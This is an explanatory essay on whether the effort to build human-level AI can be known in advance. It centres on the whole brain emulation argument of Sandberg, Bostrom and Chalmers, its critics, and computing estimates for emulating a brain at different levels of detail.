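# Can we know in advance what it will take to build human-level AI? The brain emulation argument and its critics

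## The question and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work a typical person can do. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know in advance what building one will take. Much of the debate is about whole brain emulation, the proposal to run a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. The proposal matters even to people who don't expect anyone to carry it out, because it might be a way to build human-level AI without a theory of intelligence.

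Those who think researchers can already bound the effort of building human-level AI start from the brain. It is a physical object that has human-level intelligence, so such intelligence is possible, and a good enough copy would have it too. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, proposed that making the copy requires only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that carry it from one moment to the next, not an understanding of why it is intelligent. Nick Bostrom repeated the point in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, writing that this route calls for very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory. On this view, researchers can already describe the work required, though it may be enormous.

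Many critics grant that human-level AI is possible but deny that anyone can list what it requires. To say how far off it is, a person would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to get, and that knowledge tends to come with the solution or shortly before it. In an abridged essay from the Oxford Martin School (2012), the physicist David Deutsch held that the laws of physics make artificial general intelligence (AGI, a near-synonym for human-level AI) possible, but that nobody was close to knowing what brains do to achieve it. Even Chalmers (2010), who argues from brain emulation to human-level AI in *The Singularity*, wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

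### Four things a person might know

"Knowing what it will take" can mean at least four things: knowing that human-level AI is possible; knowing a sufficient route, meaning a list of steps that would produce it if completed, whether or not easier routes exist; knowing which steps the easiest route needs; or knowing when human-level AI will be built.

An example shows how different these can be. Suppose a town on a wide river has no bridge, but an old stone one has stood for two centuries a day's walk upstream, where the river is just as wide. The townspeople know that a bridge over this river is possible because they can go and look at one. They also know a way to build their own: measure the old bridge block by block, cut the same blocks, and lay them in the same order on the same kind of ground. They don't need to know why an arch stays up. But they don't know whether an engineer could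 build a steel bridge for a tenth of the money, and they can't predict what year their bridge will open, since that depends on the quarry, the budget and how much the council cares.

The townspeople could also be wrong about what copying the bridge requires. If the old bridge rests on timber piles under the riverbed and nobody thinks to dig, their list will leave out a step and the copy will fall into the river. A list is enough only if it includes everything that matters, and whether the list for the brain does is an open technical question.

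The steps must also be ones that somebody could carry out. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom mentions AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would be superintelligent if a computer could run it. AIXI is a complete recipe, but nobody can use it because it needs a physically impossible amount of computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise concede that even if a general-purpose computer can in principle compute whatever a brain computes, the computation may not be feasible.

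People have sometimes known that a technology was possible without knowing when it would arrive. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw nuclear chain reactions. Szilard was able to warn the United States about atomic weapons in 1939, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years.

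The two camps disagree less than it first seems once one separates the four. Bostrom claims that human-level AI is possible and that there is a route sufficient to reach it. He also says that several paths should get there eventually, that nobody knows which will get there first, and that he has no strong opinion about the date, so he already grants much of what the critics argue. The economist Robin Hanson goes further. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he lists what emulation would need (cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell) and expects that all of it will probably be good enough within roughly a century. His prediction about dates needs more support than the claim that his list is complete. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, argues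 that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, which is compatible with the view that an emulation would think.

Treating the four as one also makes people look inconsistent when they may not be. Another forum post, *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, complains that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described future AI in an interview as systems "that we don't know how to build" while talking as though somebody were sure to build them soon. A person can consistently be sure that something is possible without knowing how to make it, but the claim that it will happen soon needs separate evidence.

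### Neurons, connections and arithmetic

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells. When those signals excite it enough, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) to the cells it connects to. The connection points are called synapses. Schons's figures imply between three and six thousand synapses per neuron, or a few hundred trillion in the whole brain.

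A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to individual synapses. Researchers make one by chemically preserving dead brain tissue, slicing it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, imaging each slice, and tracing every cell from slice to slice. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that wiring alone does not show how often a neuron fires or how strongly one cell affects the next, so researchers also need recordings from living animals.

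A brain's synapses also strengthen or weaken with use, and over longer periods connections grow and disappear. These changes are called plasticity, and Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* repeats a slogan that roughly describes one of the rules they follow, "cells that fire together, wire together." Learning depends on these rules, so a copy that had the brain's wiring but not its plasticity rules would presumably be unable to learn anything after the scan. It might answer questions, but it could not learn a new job, so by most definitions it would not be human-level AI.

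A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a computer performs per second. To run a model brain, a computer repeatedly calculates what each digital neuron does next, given its inputs, and each update takes some number of operations. Schons estimates that a fairly simple digital neuron needs one to ten million operations per second, about what it takes to drag a tiny emoji across a slide with a mouse. Multiplying by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives an estimate for a whole brain, though published estimates differ by many factors of ten because researchers disagree about how much detail each neuron needs.

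### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. An emulator is a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one, so that the old software runs on it. Hanson points out that one can write an emulator without understanding how the old software works, which is why the idea is appealing for brains. The writer Timothy B. Lee, replying to Hanson in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), thought the term was misleading. He argued that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both, and nobody designed the brain. His objection concerns whether brain emulation would work and doesn't affect the definition.

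For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They also give a formal version. Let a system have a state x(t), an input I and an output O(t), with rules f and g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f under a one-to-one relabeling of the states. An emulation therefore has to go through the same steps as the original, while a simulation may get the right outputs through a clever choice of G.

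This is probably too much to ask of any model of a brain, if taken strictly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the brain can grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that real brains are full of noise and still think. They suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then do something the brain might have done, if not exactly what it did.

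Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and tie it to "a chosen level of biophysical detail". They define an emulation as a model that matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at that level. Because the level is chosen, a model can count as an emulation at the level of whole neurons and leave out everything that happens among the molecules inside them. So they add a list of minimum properties, including wiring accuracy, cell-type variety and plasticity, and they reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the minimum is a candidate, and its accuracy is measured separately.

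They illustrate this with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory trace, the physical change that the childhood event left behind, and would either recall the event or report that it could not. The diary model has no such trace, and more training on the diary would not supply one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

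This is a thought experiment, not a test result, and it sets a harder standard than human-level AI requires. A machine that makes up its childhood could still keep accounts or prove theorems. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which matches ours by any means. The diary model's failure to be a particular person is weak evidence about whether a language model trained on far more than a diary could do a person's work.

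The example does explain why the sufficiency argument relies on emulation. A system trained to imitate outputs may fail in any situation missing from its training data, but a copy of the mechanism will also behave like the original in new situations, provided that it includes whatever produces the behaviour.

### How high the bar stands

Whether human-level AI is far off, near or already here depends a good deal on who defines it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists. R&D World reported that he defined it as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, so by his own account today's AI would not meet a definition that required building such a company.

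Expert surveys often define human-level AI more strictly, as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Bostrom used this definition when he reported a survey of AI researchers that gave a 50% probability by 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts it with a much stricter one, AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecast date for one definition doesn't apply to the other. Chalmers similarly distinguishes AI at least as intelligent as an average human from AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He allows up to decades to get from the first to the second, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

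*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets its standard between the two, at a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems against it in ten areas of cognition. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness. Such a score measures how much remains on the chosen scales, but not how hard GPT-5's remaining 43 points will be to gain or what would produce them.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and the tools available to them. *Learning to Play* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can, and then remarks that very few humans are equally good at everything. Read literally, that definition requires more than any single person can do. Naming a population and a set of tasks, as the survey definition does, removes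 some of the vagueness, but probably not all of it.

The choice of standard matters to the brain-copying argument. A faithful copy of one ordinary person could do some jobs and learn others but could not practise most professions. To meet the survey definition, somebody would have to copy many people, or train many copies of one. Matching the best people in every field would require scanning their brains, and even then the copies would start out no better than the originals, apart from any gain in speed. Deutsch instead counts a program as an AGI only if it has every cognitive ability characteristic of people, above all the ability to create new explanations. A successful emulation would automatically meet that standard because it would have all the abilities of the person it copied, while a conventional program might do most of the world's office work and still fall short.

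## The argument that copying a brain would be enough

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote the case for brain copying as a short formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which line was wrong. Chalmers calls something a machine if it consists of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way. The argument then runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
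2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is an organ and every other organ seems to be a machine. For the second, he claims that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, so it could emulate any machine by simulating its physics. He adds that people keep getting better at modelling living things. The third premise is close to a definition, because he uses "emulation" to mean something that reproduces at least the approximate patterns of a person's behavior, and he counts anything that does so as AI.

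"Before long" means within centuries. Chalmers chose this to be conservative, since many advocates spoke of decades. When Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar in cultural studies, objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate in time, Chalmers replied with a schedule. He gave researchers until the end of this century to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well, another century for whatever else inside neurons matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these were rough guesses. Allowing nearly three hundred years makes the second premise much easier to accept, but it leaves the argument of little use to someone who wants to know whether human-level AI will arrive in their lifetime.

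"Absent defeaters" sets aside cases in which people could build AI but don't. Chalmers mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He doesn't count everything that might stop AI as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be nearly empty ("there will be AI unless there isn't"). If brains turn out to be too hard to scan, for example, the second line of the argument is false. He concedes that the border is blurry and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it. This matters when asking how much effort AI will take, because if an emulation would cost more than the world produces in a year, it is unclear whether people lack the capacity to build it or only the money. Prinz (2013), commenting on Chalmers's further conclusion that superintelligence will follow, pointed out that its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are, which is also true of human-level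 AI.

Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He later gave this argument a secondary role. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, and we would not be here to notice if it had failed. This objection does not affect the emulation argument, because a working brain can be copied however much luck it took to evolve.

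The idea is older than Chalmers's version. In *Mind Children* (1988), which Chalmers names as a likely influence on him, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain bit by bit with a computer program. Robin Hanson was writing about the economics of copyable brains by 1994. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a two-day workshop with specialists in brain scanning, computing and neurobiology, which Hanson attended. Sandberg and Bostrom based their 2008 report on it, and Chalmers took his use of the word "emulation" from that report. Bostrom described emulation as one path to superintelligence in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014).

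### What the copiers would not need to know

The argument so far is that human-level AI will be possible. Sandberg and Bostrom extend it to the effort required by claiming, under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding", that copying a brain takes mostly detail knowledge. This means knowing how a piece of cortex is organized and how it responds to signals, which they distinguish from functional understanding, or knowing why it is organized that way.

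They give the example of brain rhythms. Suppose the brain joins the features of an object (its color, shape, and position) into a single idea by making groups of neurons fire in step. A programmer who had never heard of this could still build a correct model of the neurons and their connections, and the model neurons would fire in step because the real ones do.

If this is right, the remaining work is measurement and engineering. The steps are to scan a brain, turn the images into a software model, and run the model on a large enough computer. Each step can be broken into specific tasks, such as identifying the synapses and estimating their strength. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast this with ordinary AI research, which in their view had no clear measure of how far it was from success.

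The Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, an advocate's essay, calls the method "Blind Replication" and acknowledges that people who copy a device without understanding it can't safely change it, because they can't predict how a change will affect the rest. Chalmers similarly observes that making an already accurate emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent, so the method might produce human-level AI but nothing beyond it.

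Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation needs some functional understanding of the brain, for two reasons. A brain contains far more detail than anyone could record, so researchers need theories to decide which details to look for. They also need to know roughly what a piece of brain does before they can test whether a model of it works. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom suggest starting with something like the retina, which scientists already understand fairly well. The amount of understanding needed also depends on how coarse the copy is. Building a model out of whole brain regions would require deep knowledge of what each region computes. The claim that no theory is necessary is most believable for a model made of molecules, which would require mostly basic physics, but that model would also be the hardest to run because it would need an enormous computer.

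### The assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom follow the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that people who propose a technology that doesn't exist yet should list their assumptions and how to test them. They list eight assumptions.

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything about the mind depends on the physical world (convenient, but not strictly necessary) |
| Multiple realizability | Different physical materials can produce the same mental state (necessary only if the copy is to be conscious) |
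| Computability | A computer can compute what the brain does, or whatever it can't compute makes no difference to behavior |
| Non-organicism | It is enough to know the parts and how they interact |
| Scale separation | At some level between atoms and the whole brain, a copy can leave out all the finer detail |
| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately |
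| Simulation tractability | A computer that somebody could actually build can run the model |
| Brain-centeredness | A copy needs the brain and some of the body, but not the whole body |

Non-organicism is another name for the "little need for understanding" claim. Elsewhere, the report calls it an important hypothesis, which seems right, since nobody has yet shown that a human brain can be built without understanding it.

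Scale separation, component tractability and simulation tractability must also all hold at the same level of detail. It would not help if researchers understood molecules perfectly but no computer could simulate a brain's worth of them, or if computers could easily run a model of brain regions but nobody knew how to write one. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* argues that attempts at emulation would test many of the assumptions, because a model built on a false one should behave differently from the animal it copies.

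### Penrose and the brain as a machine

J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in the 1990s used Gödel's theorem to argue that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". The system can't prove G, so G is true, and they argued that a human mathematician can see that it is. If humans can do this for every such system, then no human is such a system.

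Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, sees reasons to doubt that humans can know, for every system, that its Gödel sentence G is true. The usual reason is that they must first know that the system is consistent. They may be able to know this for textbook arithmetic, but nobody could check it for a system as complicated as a whole brain.

Suppose Penrose is right anyway. As Chalmers reports his view, the brain is a mechanism, but it depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes, because nothing in his argument requires AI to be an ordinary computer program. This is a good defence of the possibility of AI, but it leaves most of the claim about effort undefended. The computability assumption would be false, so a faster computer wouldn't help. The builders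 would need new physics and a way to build hardware that uses it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that simulating every particle in a brain would plausibly work even if "quantum mind" theories are correct. That may answer theories based on ordinary quantum mechanics, which a computer can simulate in principle, but it doesn't answer Penrose, who thinks the relevant processes can't be simulated.

Chalmers thinks a more important objection to the first premise is that some part of the mind might be nonphysical and still affect the brain. He sees little evidence for this, but he doesn't consider the question settled while people know so little about consciousness. If there were such a part, a perfect copy of the physical brain might lack it.

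### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith believe that the mind is entirely physical, but that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They make the case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025; first published 2022). Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can adequately model a system, no amount of computing will reproduce what it does. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can adequately model a complex system, and that the brain is a complex system.

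Landgrebe and Smith had earlier applied the same reasoning to conversation in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that there can be no mathematical model of human dialogue, so no program can implement one, and so there can be no AGI. Language models have since become good enough at conversation that this version of the argument looks much weaker, although Landgrebe and Smith still class these models as partial ones that get things like syntax mostly right.

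By Simon's account, Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term for systems with seven features. Such a system gains and loses parts over time. Its parts affect one another in many different ways, and several physical forces act at once. It runs on energy from outside, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and tiny differences in its starting state can become large later. It is also non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over many cases can mislead about what happens in one case over time.

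Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by a factor of

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

per round. But one player who keeps going will see about as many good rounds as bad ones, so that player's wealth changes by a factor of about

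√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

per round. After a hundred rounds the expected wealth is more than a hundred times the stake, while a typical player has about half a percent of the stake left. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a system trained on past data has no guarantee of doing well in a world of this kind.

Non-ergodicity may well be a difficulty for AI that learns from data. It is less clear why it would be a problem for an emulation, which would compute a person's behavior from the parts of the brain rather than infer it from samples. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone can simulate it with a coin and a pocket calculator. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is far simpler than a real complex system, but then they need something besides non-ergodicity to show that the brain is impossible to copy.

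They claim that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations, parameters and starting state, not that its behavior would be uncomputable if someone had them. For a brain, they say, one would have to specify the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information.

This objection identifies a real gap in Chalmers's second line. He supports that line by claiming that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. But simulating a particular brain requires a description of that brain, and his claim doesn't show that anyone can obtain one. The figure of 10²⁶ particles is less persuasive because it assumes a particle-by-particle copy, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect a much coarser copy to be enough.

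William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, wrote the most detailed reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that no known mathematical method can model complex systems, or that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires the second meaning. They compare their claim to Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But Turing proved his result, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. He instead finds statements about "existing" mathematics and an appeal to the authority of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in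 mathematics bigger than the invention of calculus. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

His other reply is that a machine doesn't need a perfect model. People drive cars, hold conversations and get through emergencies with a very incomplete picture of the world, and they make mistakes. There is also no generic human brain. People's abilities cover a range, and a machine's abilities only have to fall within that range.

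Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, grant that computers can partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now, but a good weather model left running for two months will still produce realistic rain, wind and sunny afternoons. Similarly, an emulation could fail to predict what a particular person will say next March and still behave as some competent person might. Simon makes much the same distinction between copying a type of brain and copying an individual brain, and he thinks the argument against emulation works only by conflating the two.

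This also deals with Landgrebe and Smith's objection that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single path and couldn't predict an open environment. Both are also true of people.

Rapaport's replies support AI in general more than they support brain copying, though. He doesn't think AI researchers need to emulate a brain, and he compares the demand for emulation to insisting that the only way to the moon is by ladder. The possibility that a partial model is enough is a fair reason to reject an impossibility claim, but a weaker reason to believe that any particular partial model will be enough. Copying was appealing because the copy would include whatever makes the brain intelligent, even if nobody knew what that was. Once researchers leave things out, they need a reason to think those things don't matter.

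### Whether the copy would count as AI

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block deny that an emulated brain would necessarily have a mind. They argue that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does and still understand and feel nothing, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Fabiano suggests in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* that consciousness is perhaps the most debated point in the argument.

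Chalmers disagrees with Searle but recognizes that his own argument doesn't require Searle to be wrong. In the argument, he measures intelligence by behavior alone, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. Searle's objection concerns what goes on inside a system that already behaves correctly. An emulation that wrote sound legal opinions would change the legal profession whether or not it was conscious. Human-level AI requires only the ability to do the work. Consciousness would matter here only if the brain needed it to produce the behavior and no computer could reproduce its effects, and that would be an objection to one of the argument's first two lines.

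Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also argues directly that the copy would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behavior never changes. If consciousness vanished along the way, either replacing a single neuron ended it, or it faded gradually while the person kept sincerely saying that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. But the thought experiment assumes that devices can match neurons perfectly, so it isn't evidence that anyone will be able to make them.

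The harder question about the third line is what counts as having emulated a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the criteria for success by level. The lowest levels are an inventory of the brain's parts (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines the two (2), none of which is an emulation. At level 3 the model runs and shows a good range of the basic activity typical of a brain, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. At level 4 it shows the full range of behavior and learning typical of the species. At level 5 it resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. The top three levels are a copy that can fill a person's social role (6a), one that is conscious (6b) and one that is the same person (6c).

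A level 3 model could sleep and wake convincingly but be unable to do a job. The level that matches human-level AI is 6a, which Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate with a copy that can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. At the limit, people who knew the original couldn't tell whether answers came from the person or the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom believe that reaching 6a requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. But they also call the top three criteria, including 6a, poorly understood and hard to measure, and they say it isn't obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would guarantee them. Their report mostly covers levels 1 to 5, so their plan stops just short of the level that matters most here.

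The gap may be fairly narrow. A level 5 copy of an accountant would have most of her memories and skills, so it could probably do her accounting work. Level 6a also requires other people to accept the copy in its role. A firm might refuse to employ a capable emulation, but human-level AI requires only the capability. A level 4 copy, by contrast, would have a human capacity to learn but no particular person's education, so somebody might have to raise and teach it.

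Either copy would also need some kind of body and surroundings to use it in. Brains constantly get signals from the eyes, skin and gut, and a brain model with no input might not behave like a working brain. Two other commentators on Chalmers raised related worries: Francis Heylighen that AI would leave out embodiment, and Chris Nunn that it would leave out culture. Chalmers answered that the builders can include both by giving the AI a robot body among other intelligent systems, or by simulating the surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom already include a simulated body on their list, and they propose testing it by connecting a real animal's nervous system to it and seeing whether the animal is fooled.

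Culture seems easier to supply than a body, at least for a copy of an adult, who has already absorbed a culture and could keep living in it through a screen or a robot. The body is harder to judge because nobody knows how much of it matters. Rapaport points out that the brain's control of heartbeat and breathing could be involved in thinking. If so, the copiers would have to measure more things and include more of the body in the model.

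These objections do little to weaken the claim that human-level AI is possible. Even if Penrose is right, the brain is still a mechanism that engineers might imitate. Searle's objection does not rule out a machine that behaves like a person, and Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that nobody can model a brain with the mathematics available now. To deny the possibility outright, one would have to hold that the brain relies on something no artifact could ever have, and there is little evidence for that.

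The argument that copying a brain would be enough depends on several conditions. There must be a level of detail coarse enough for a real computer to run and fine enough to include everything that matters. Researchers must also be able to measure a brain at that level and work out the rules its parts follow. If these conditions hold, a copy should be able to do a person's work, and nobody would need a theory of intelligence to make it. Chalmers's argument gives some reason to expect that they will hold eventually, but it doesn't identify the level of detail, which largely determines the resources needed to make the copy.

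## How much of the brain would have to be copied

A natural answer is "neuron-level knowledge", which means knowing how neurons behave and how they connect, but not modeling the molecules inside them. This answer combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a copy of a brain can ignore whatever is smaller than a neuron. The second is that researchers can find out everything about neurons that the copy needs.

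### Whether a copy can ignore small things

A copy of the brain can leave out small-scale detail only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that one can predict what happens at a larger scale without tracking everything at smaller ones. Sandberg and Bostrom give lasers and computers as examples of scale separation. A physicist can model how a laser beam grows and fades without following each atom, and a programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the electric currents that carry them. Their counterexample is a turbulent fluid, in which nobody can predict the large swirls without also simulating the small ones.

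Nobody knows whether the brain is more like the computer or the fluid. Stimulating a single neuron has influenced animals' decisions about what they sensed, so a tiny disturbance can sometimes change behavior. This is a reason to doubt that a copy would work if its smallest unit were bigger than a neuron, but it doesn't show that the parts inside a neuron need to be copied separately.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and attended the 2007 Oxford workshop, is fairly optimistic. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argued that much of what neurons do makes the brain more predictable. For example, they fire in bursts, and groups of them carry the same signal. He compared a brain copy to digital audio, which never reproduces a sound exactly but keeps what listeners care about. A brain that works reliably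 despite so much noise probably doesn't depend on the position of every molecule.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the separation might lie. Perhaps a simple model of how a synapse passes on signals can replace its chemistry, or perhaps a model has to include the concentration of each chemical but not the individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could treat whole columns of cortical neurons as single units. If there is no separation, they accept that brain emulation is infeasible.

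### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible copies by level of detail, using a scale adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Starting at level 4, each level includes what the previous one covers and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | What brain modules or regions do, and how they connect | No estimate |
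| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes are | 10³⁰ |
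| 10 | Positions of single molecules | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate |

A more detailed copy of the brain needs less theory but more data and computing. A level 2 model has only about 100,000 regions and ten million connections, which would take up some 30 megabytes, but the modeler would have to know what each region computes. A level 5 model requires a good deal of both membrane physics and data. A level 10 model requires the type, position and velocity of about 10²⁵ molecules.

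When the organizers informally polled the workshop, most people expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Even within levels 4 to 6, the computing requirement ranges from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a factor of ten million. "Neuron-level" could describe level 4, where each neuron is a single unit, or level 5, where the model divides each neuron into parts. The choice matters because a neuron's branches can combine their inputs in complicated ways, so one cell may work like a small network.

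The full range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s covers levels 3 to 9. Zanichelli and colleagues gave the same range in 2025 because researchers still haven't established which level is enough.

### Working out level 4

The figure for level 4 comes from multiplying three numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ synapses, ten operations to update each one, and a thousand updates per second:

10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

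Their table gives 10¹⁸, which seems to be an error. A factor of ten hardly matters in a range this wide, but the error is a reason to be cautious about the exponents.

One can redo the sum with more recent inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.1 milliseconds as the typical time step, which means 10,000 updates per second. Schons's figures imply about 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If each update still takes ten operations, then the synapses need

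3 × 10¹⁴ × 10 × 10⁴ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Simulating the neurons adds very little to the computation needed for the synapses. In the simplest spiking model, leaky integrate-and-fire, inputs charge the neuron up, the charge slowly leaks away, and the neuron fires and resets if the charge reaches a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues put the computation for this model at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond per neuron. At 40, all 86 billion neurons need about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the synapses need.

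Most of that synapse work is wasted, because most synapses are idle at any given moment. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the average neuron fires ten times per second, the total for the synapses falls to

3 × 10¹⁴ × 10 × 10 = 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

This is a thousand times less computation for the same biological detail. The reduction could be smaller in practice, since keeping track of a vast number of spikes also takes computation. Still, the level of detail alone doesn't determine how much computation is needed.

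Zanichelli and colleagues develop two scenarios. One uses integrate-and-fire neurons, and the other divides each neuron into five compartments and includes synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither includes glia, neuromodulators or long-term plasticity, so neither emulation could form new memories. The totals for both scenarios are therefore too low for an emulation that could hold a job for long.

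### Three things to know about neurons

Even at a fixed level of detail, "neuron-level knowledge" includes knowing the wiring, how each type of cell turns its inputs into outputs, and the plasticity rules. Researchers could know one of these without the others.

The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. But researchers have complete wiring maps of some small animals and know how to make more. Preserved tissue lasts, so they can take as long as they need to map it. Zanichelli and colleagues consider mapping a mammal's wiring technically challenging but see no fundamental obstacle.

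The usual connectome maps may still miss gap junctions, where channels join two cells directly and let electrical signals pass between them. The membranes at a gap junction are only about two nanometres apart, but connectome researchers typically aim for a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres, which is enough for ordinary synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom describe gap junctions as relatively rare in mammals, though the retina and some other areas have them.

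The input-output rules are harder to determine. Physiologists have good methods for a single cell in a dish. They inject current, record the cell's response, and have a computer adjust a model until its response matches. Nobody can do this for 86 billion cells, so anyone copying a brain would have to infer most of the rules from scans. Sandberg and Bostrom call this the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan.

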